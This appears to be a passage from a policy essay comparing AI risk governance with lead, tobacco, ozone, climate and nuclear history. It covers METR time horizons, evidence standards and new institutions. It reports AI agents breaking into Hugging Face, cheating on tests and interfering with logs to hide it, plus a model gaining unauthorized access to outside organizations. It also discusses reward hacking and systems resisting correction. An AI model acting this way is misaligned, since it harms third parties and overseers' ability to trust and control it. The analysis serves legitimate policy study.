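Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat technology as the driver of events and leave out the social mechanisms that would slow or redirect it. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it would fail. Jedlička expects people to organize against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and serious conflicts over it.

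Expectations alone can change what happens. If customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society with a similar cause: people anticipating very advanced AI before it exists.

There is already some evidence of opposition. Voter surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). But opposition can last a long time without succeeding. Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton argued against leaded gasoline in 1925, yet its use grew for decades. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but a violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster.

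Other researchers still consider sudden failure the main danger. They usually argue that a system can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on and acquires resources, so a very capable system with a badly chosen goal might resist correction. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. AI systems would then help build their successors, and their abilities might improve faster than smaller harms could accumulate.

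The best reason to prioritize sudden failure is that people would have no time to correct a mistake. A gradual loss of influence leaves time, although the history of lead and carbon dioxide suggests that governments may not use it. The two dangers can also combine, because a society that depended on AI for most of its decisions would find it harder to shut down a system that went wrong.

### What researchers measure

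The best-known measurement series on AI tracks time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. As of November 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In July, a UN scientific panel gave a longer doubling time of four to seven months for AI task complexity, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

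A model may not reliably complete tasks as long as its horizon. If its horizon is 24 hours and k is 1, for example, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about six hours.

A second series, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, analyzed whether progress has sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have improved as fast.

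AI progress is harder to track consistently than carbon dioxide. Keeling's analyser could measure 313 ppm and 430 ppm equally well, but a test of AI stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Replacing it with a harder test is expensive. A laboratory would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours.

Surveys also track how many people use AI at work. Figures on AI's abilities and use are like records of the amount of lead that refiners added to gasoline. AI has no equivalent of the national blood tests that showed how much of that lead had reached people. No established data series tracks how dependent people have become on AI, how often managers approve its recommendations without checking them, or how much control people have lost.

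Li and colleagues explain why such harms are hard to measure. A tester can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record. If a lonely person talks to a chatbot more and more, the chatbot may be causing the loneliness, responding to it or both. Researchers also have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average can hide severe harm to one group. Some changes are good, as in studies where people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

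Labour's share of GDP could be one long-running indicator of gradual disempowerment, since it shows how much of a country's income depends on human work. But it would fall only after AI had started replacing workers on a large scale, and it doesn't measure disempowerment in culture or government.

### How much proof to require

The UN panel warned in its July 2026 preliminary report that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Researchers disagree about what governments should do in the meantime.

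One view is that governments should first establish the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology. If a criminal has a 2% chance of making a poison with a search engine and 3% with a chatbot, the marginal risk is one percentage point. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand this difference. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

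Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and failures that have never happened leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure per launch would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine missions in a row.

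Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with older arguments for delay. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues therefore propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents.

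The quotations prove less than the paper suggests. By 1965 dozens of studies had linked smoking with lung cancer, but nobody has a comparable record for the worst risks of AI. Asking for more evidence of those risks is therefore reasonable, even though it had become obstructive in the case of smoking. Leaded gasoline is a better precedent for the paper's argument, because regulators in 1925 had little evidence of harm from exhaust and left the companies to collect the rest. Requiring independent research would have been useful whatever the results.

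The two sides also agree on more than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues criticize five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing their ties to companies, but two of the five later worked with him on a report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and it endorses much of what Casper and colleagues want. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend disclosure requirements, independent checks, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm. They count history, modelling and simulation as evidence, and point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

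The report uses tobacco to show how an early chance to regulate can be wasted. The companies lobbied for a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and opposed stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal rules then overrode stricter efforts by states. Disclosure would not have been enough, because the companies also distorted public evidence. The report therefore recommends that outsiders verify companies' claims.

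Its energy case concerns forecasts. In 1980 the Stanford engineer John Laurmann warned a task force of the American Petroleum Institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". About six months later, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have helped governments act sooner. This is plausible but uncertain, because governments could already get similar warnings from their own scientists. The report states that it does not assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies.

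Another worry is that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. The study did not examine private lobbying or unpublished company research, which mattered more in the history of tobacco.

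### New institutions and their older counterparts

Governments have set up several institutions for AI that resemble those for slower harms.

| Institution | Older counterpart | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Publishes yearly reports and shorter briefs, but does not prescribe policy | First met in March 2026; preliminary report in July and first brief in September |
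| **Council of Europe convention on AI** | Framework conventions on climate and tobacco | Sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law; no numerical limits | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members |
| **EU AI Act** | Pollution laws enforced with inspections and fines | The European Commission can demand information and access to general-purpose models, have them withdrawn and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover | These powers began on 2 August 2026; some duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 |
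| **California's SB 53** | Laws that make factories report toxic releases | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect in January 2026 |

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members to serve in a personal capacity. Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to reject the conclusions later. The AI panel's findings need no such approval, so it could publish a brief on a July incident by September, but governments may feel less bound by the findings. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

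Like earlier framework conventions, the Council of Europe convention asks little of its members at first. It exempts national security and gives each country considerable freedom in applying the rules to private companies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict treaties tend to attract fewer members. Broad agreements also take longer. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade talks that began in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be worse than several scattered ones, since it might block better efforts.

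Governments are still looking for something stronger. Uuk's newsletter reports that the European Union has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and that campaigners want the EU to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board.

Laws also need a threshold for which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and places its strictest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Calculations are easy to count, but they are an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model below the EU's threshold could in two years match one that needs 8 × 10²⁵ calculations today. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that governments be ready to change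 both the thresholds and what they measure.

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Companies still write most of these thresholds themselves, but the thresholds can change what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under Kehoe's rule for leaded gasoline, the company would instead have waited for proof of danger.

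Incident reporting has worked well in aviation and medicine, but it suits sudden failures better than gradual ones. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a hundred million people slowly became worse at thinking for themselves, there would be no incident to report. The EU's broader definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, so European regulators could in principle ask companies to assess gradual effects too.

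### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Painter said the agents had been cheating on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

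In a separate incident that summer, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

The Hugging Face incident comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim and revealed the possibility of greater harm. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined in a real system. The panel also gave a more ordinary explanation, that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either.

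American politicians from both parties responded first by demanding information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called it reckless that testing had continued after the behaviour was detected, and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing on 30 September.

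At the hearing, Hawley suggested that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an AI agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Senators disagreed about whether tighter rules would let China get ahead. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would leave AI agents uncontrolled. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. The company calls the claim "completely without merit".

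The European Union could act under an existing law. Its power to demand access to leading models took effect days after the hack, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. In November it asked for more information, including the number of incidents and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

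The scope of the EU AI Act is uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that companies had to report the Hugging Face incident but may not have to report future ones. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public.

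It is too early to say whether the incident will lead to lasting rules. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The California report gives a less encouraging example from computing. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread by itself to 5–10% of computers on the internet. The government prosecuted him, but policymakers did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix once the internet was commercial.

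The incident is evidence that AI can produce a focusing event. But it drew attention to a sudden failure, agents breaking out of a test, and governments learned almost nothing from it about dependence on AI or a gradual loss of influence. The deaths at the Standard Oil plant in 1924 had similarly drawn attention to the factories and away from the exhaust.

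## Where the comparisons with AI break down

The remedies for lead may not work for AI, even though the Standard Oil deaths and the Hugging Face incident drew attention in similar ways. AI changes faster than any pollutant did, its worst harms are still forecasts, and governments want more of it.

### Speed

Governments took only 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If that trend held for 30 months, time horizons would double a little over eight times, which multiplies them by:

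2^(30 / 3.6) ≈ 320

The best public AI models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. If that task length grew 320-fold over 30 months, it would exceed four years of full-time work. Over the same period, carbon dioxide in the air would rise by about 1.5% at its recent rate.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% change in either direction would put the rise between about 190-fold and 610-fold. With the UN panel's slower estimate of four to seven months, the rise would be between 20-fold and 180-fold.

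Equal multiples may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The last 320-fold rise, from about five minutes to 27 hours, included most of that easier range, so the next one could be harder.

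METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and reports that models do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At the current doubling rate, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only 18 months, or five doublings. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

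Even a 20-fold rise would cause problems for a treaty that sets a numerical limit and then takes years to ratify. In 1987, ozone negotiators limited much the same chemicals they had discussed in 1985, but by the time AI negotiators agreed on a limit, the models it covered might no longer be in use.

Weapons treaties took even longer. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that armies first used chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915, and that governments banned their use in 1925 but agreed on a comprehensive treaty only in 1993. Governments could learn from seeing these weapons used, but Dasdan argues that rules for the most powerful AI would have to come before it is deployed, and conjectures that this leaves less time.

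A time horizon measures what AI can do, though, and harm may grow more slowly than capability. People become dependent on AI only as companies, schools and governments reorganize their work around it. Rapid progress in AI is therefore a bigger problem for fixed limits on models than for efforts to track dependence.

### Harms that are still forecasts

Researchers counted the deaths from smoking and explained how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control or that people will gradually lose their influence.

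Forecasts of AI are also unstable. Dasdan cites a 2023 survey of experts whose combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Exxon's scientists, by contrast, predicted the rate of warming fairly accurately decades ahead. Forecasting AI's harms also requires further assumptions beyond those needed to forecast its abilities.

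People sometimes act on a threat before anyone has measured the harm. Americans gave up CFC sprays before anyone had detected ozone loss, because chemists had described a mechanism that other scientists could test. The lack of an agreed mechanism may therefore be a greater obstacle to governing AI than the lack of measured harm.

Thin evidence also makes manufactured doubt harder to recognize. An AI executive who doubts that models will seize power may be protecting the company, but may also be sincere and right.

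### Benefits without a substitute

Cigarettes do so little good that a price rise that cut sales by 8% was almost pure gain for public health. An 8% cut in the use of AI would prevent some harm but also some useful work. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, argues that this makes restraint harder to argue for than it was with fossil fuels, because some people expect AI to help cure cancer and nobody expected that of fossil fuels. But this understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which include heat, transport and electricity. Those benefits explain much of the delay in acting on climate change.

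Antibiotics are a closer comparison, because using them causes both the benefit and the harm. Governments had the most success restricting the use of antibiotics to make livestock grow faster, which had low value. An equivalent policy for AI would restrict particular uses and leave the rest alone.

Another option is to help society withstand AI's harms. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the path to harm into four steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, its use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. For example, a developer builds a model that writes convincing emails, a criminal gets access to it and uses it to steal a password, and a hospital loses its records. Blocking the model would also stop people from using it for legitimate writing, but a hospital with good backups can restore its records no matter which model the criminal used.

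Climate campaigners resisted the idea of adaptation for years. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, and adaptation is still underfunded. But adaptation works best against harms that people notice. If people gradually lost influence over their institutions to AI, they would also be losing the means to adapt.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Refrigerator makers could change the gas and keep selling refrigerators, but no other technology does what AI does. Fossil fuels had no cheap substitute at first either. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, and solar power has since become cheaper than coal. According to the essay, safe AI is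 unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI in the same way.

Drivers gave up lead without giving up gasoline. AI could change in a similar way only if developers can remove a dangerous ability and keep the useful ones. A company could probably remove a model's detailed knowledge of how to make a virus deadlier without losing many customers. The ability to work for days without supervision is harder to give up, because customers pay for it.

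### No world without AI to compare with

Event attribution works because researchers can use physics to estimate what the weather would have been like without human emissions. They have no comparable theory for estimating what jobs or childhood would have been like without AI.

Suppose the number of junior programmers in a country falls by 10% in three years. If it would have fallen by 2% without AI, AI accounts for 80% of the decline. If high interest rates alone would have caused a fall of 7%, AI accounts for 30%. A civil court deciding whether AI more likely than not caused a particular job loss could reach opposite verdicts, depending on which estimate it accepted.

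Comparing people who use AI with people who don't only partly shows AI's effects, because AI can affect non-users too. A translator who never uses AI still competes with translators who do. Groups that AI has hardly affected are also becoming harder to find, whereas researchers studying smoking always had plenty of non-smokers.

Responsibility is also harder to divide among AI companies. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so a company's emissions are a reasonable measure of its contribution to warming. Two chatbots with the same number of users may affect them very differently, so user numbers may be a poor measure of each company's contribution to harm. These difficulties matter most for legal claims about whole populations, like those that states brought against tobacco companies. They matter much less for a claim by a family that has a record of one person's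 messages to a chatbot.

### Systems and companies that adapt

Unlike carbon dioxide, an AI system may change its behaviour when somebody measures it. METR has to check its tests for reward hacks, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, which several people then review. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also been cheating on their tests, and they interfered with logs.

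The case for relying on long measurement series is weaker for AI. A long series reduces uncertainty when errors are random and independent. If models get better at gaming tests as they become more capable, the errors grow with the trend, and more data will not cancel them out. Bacteria also adapt, but through mutation and selection, without understanding the drug or the rules on prescribing it.

AI can also speed up its own development, which no pollutant does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".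 Days later the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra also says that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Naam's figures are a reason for doubt, because faster progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier research.

Tobacco and oil companies also adapted to scrutiny, so lessons about company behaviour apply to AI better than lessons about measurement. The lesson that companies should open their files is an exception. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. This explanation serves Anthropic's interests, but it is also plausible. A public archive of AI research could spread the methods that worry people, whereas nobody became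 better at making dangerous cigarettes by reading the tobacco archive.

### Rivalry between states

Governments see a military value in AI that they never saw in CFCs. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to govern on most of them. His main reason is that companies and armies use the same models, so a country that restricts military AI also gives up economic growth. Leading in AI also brings a country prestige, whereas having chemical weapons disgraces it. These are one author's qualitative ratings, but the point about shared civilian and military use is hard to dispute.

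Rivalry between countries could stop trade restrictions from working for AI as they did for the ozone treaty. In the earlier example with ten countries, the last one gained 4 by joining and nothing by staying out, because lost trade cancelled the 9 it would have gained from the others' phase-outs. Now suppose that every country that holds back on AI also gives an outsider a strategic advantage worth 1. The last country would still gain 4 by joining, but it would gain 9 by staying out, because the advantage from the nine others holding back cancels the lost trade.

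This assumes that an outsider can pursue AI alone without much danger to itself. Dasdan cites Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is confident the others will. Governments would then need ways to check on each other more than ways to punish. Which description fits depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is, so weak evidence of harm also makes rivalry worse.

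Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine as an example of competitive pressure, where years of talks on weapons governance did little to slow drone production. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasters expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. Dasdan accepts that this does not test whether an agreement would have worked, because the two sides had no agreement on drones.

*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against treating a rival as a permanent opponent. Many climate campaigners saw China as a wrecker after the Copenhagen conference, but China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. However, China could make money from solar panels, while a country that holds back on AI has no similar product to sell.

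### What makes AI easier to govern

Climate policy has to deal with billions of carbon dioxide emitters, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs, which relatively few companies produced.

Those companies also depend on advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control chips much as governments control uranium. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can inspect software, and one study it reviews argues that this could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. But chips emit no radiation that would reveal their location, and anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can skip the training run.

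This advantage may not last. Dasdan rates the barriers to entry as high for the most advanced models but lower, and falling, for copying and using existing ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that limiting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Slowing AI also requires less construction than stopping climate change. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that a clean energy system costs trillions of dollars and that permit rules often delay it, whereas red tape that delays AI leaves more time for safety work. The essay calls the dollar cost of AI safety trivial by comparison, but this comparison leaves out the value of medicines or other benefits that slowing AI would delay.

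Critics needed decades and a stolen box of documents to show what tobacco companies knew, whereas AI companies publish many of their own concerns about the danger. Their warnings are useful evidence, but like Kehoe's promise in 1925, they don't show that a company will stop.

### Climate change or nuclear weapons?

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* uses the climate comparison mainly as a lesson in patience. Campaigners built organizations and relationships with politicians long before clean technology was cheap, so they had detailed policies ready when Congress was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that AI policy has plenty of ideas but no broad public movement to keep up pressure after an incident. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about lost jobs and 27% about AI escaping control,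 and suggests that campaigners should talk more about everyday harms.

Other writers want to copy climate institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a blueprint for assessing the risks of AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference adopt the panel's method of reaching agreement through long discussion instead of votes. But the IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, and it aims to take five years over each one. At the current rate, AI time horizons would double more than sixteen times in five years. The method could be useful for AI, but only on a much faster timetable.

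Those who prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons usually point first to the stakes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that no analogy fits perfectly, but chooses this one because both technologies could threaten human survival and because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. These are good reasons to use the comparison to explain a danger, but they are not evidence that arms control would work for AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also describes the consequences as similar, but stresses that AI models spread at little cost once their weights are public, while a bomb needs rare materials.

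Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, failures can be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's lead. An AI treaty that froze one country's advantage would probably meet the same objection. Hatz adds that old proposals for radical measures make it easier to discuss new ones.

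The better comparison depends on the type of AI risk. The bombing of Hiroshima was sudden and unmistakable, and it gave governments a shared picture of what they had to prevent, so nuclear history is more relevant to a single AI catastrophe. Smoking and climate change are more relevant to dependence on AI or a gradual loss of human influence.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

An analogy is much more informative when two cases share whatever caused the outcome than when they merely look alike. The ozone treaty's lesson about the number of producers is promising because governments can bargain with a few companies and see what each one does. The number of producers also helps explain why governments limited HFCs but not nitrous oxide. Tobacco and AI both have rich companies and worried scientists, but that similarity alone is little help in judging which policies would work.

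Looking only at successes can make a useless policy seem essential. Suppose governments handled 20 of 100 slow harms well, and 18 of those 20 had a framework convention. If 72 of the other 80 harms also had one, governments succeeded with 18 of the 90 harms that had a convention and 2 of the 10 that did not, which is 20% in both groups.

Dasdan describes all three kinds of weapons in his comparison as cases of substantial coordination. Without a failed case, he cannot show which conditions mattered. He also emphasises verification, but the biological weapons treaty has no system for it. Either a treaty can succeed without verification, or this one succeeded less than he suggests. The second explanation has some support, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining.

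According to Hatz, researchers who study nuclear history also warn that nobody can rerun events to see what another policy would have done, and that the surviving records may be biased. Comparing chemicals regulated under the same ozone treaty reduces the first problem, but historians rarely find such convenient comparisons.

The usual list of slow harms also leaves out false alarms. In 1977 Congress required a warning on products containing the sweetener saccharin, after rats fed large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. Later research indicated that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000. Anyone who studies only tobacco, lead and ozone will therefore trust early warnings too much. The list also omits slow harms that nobody has recognized, which makes governments' record look better than it is.
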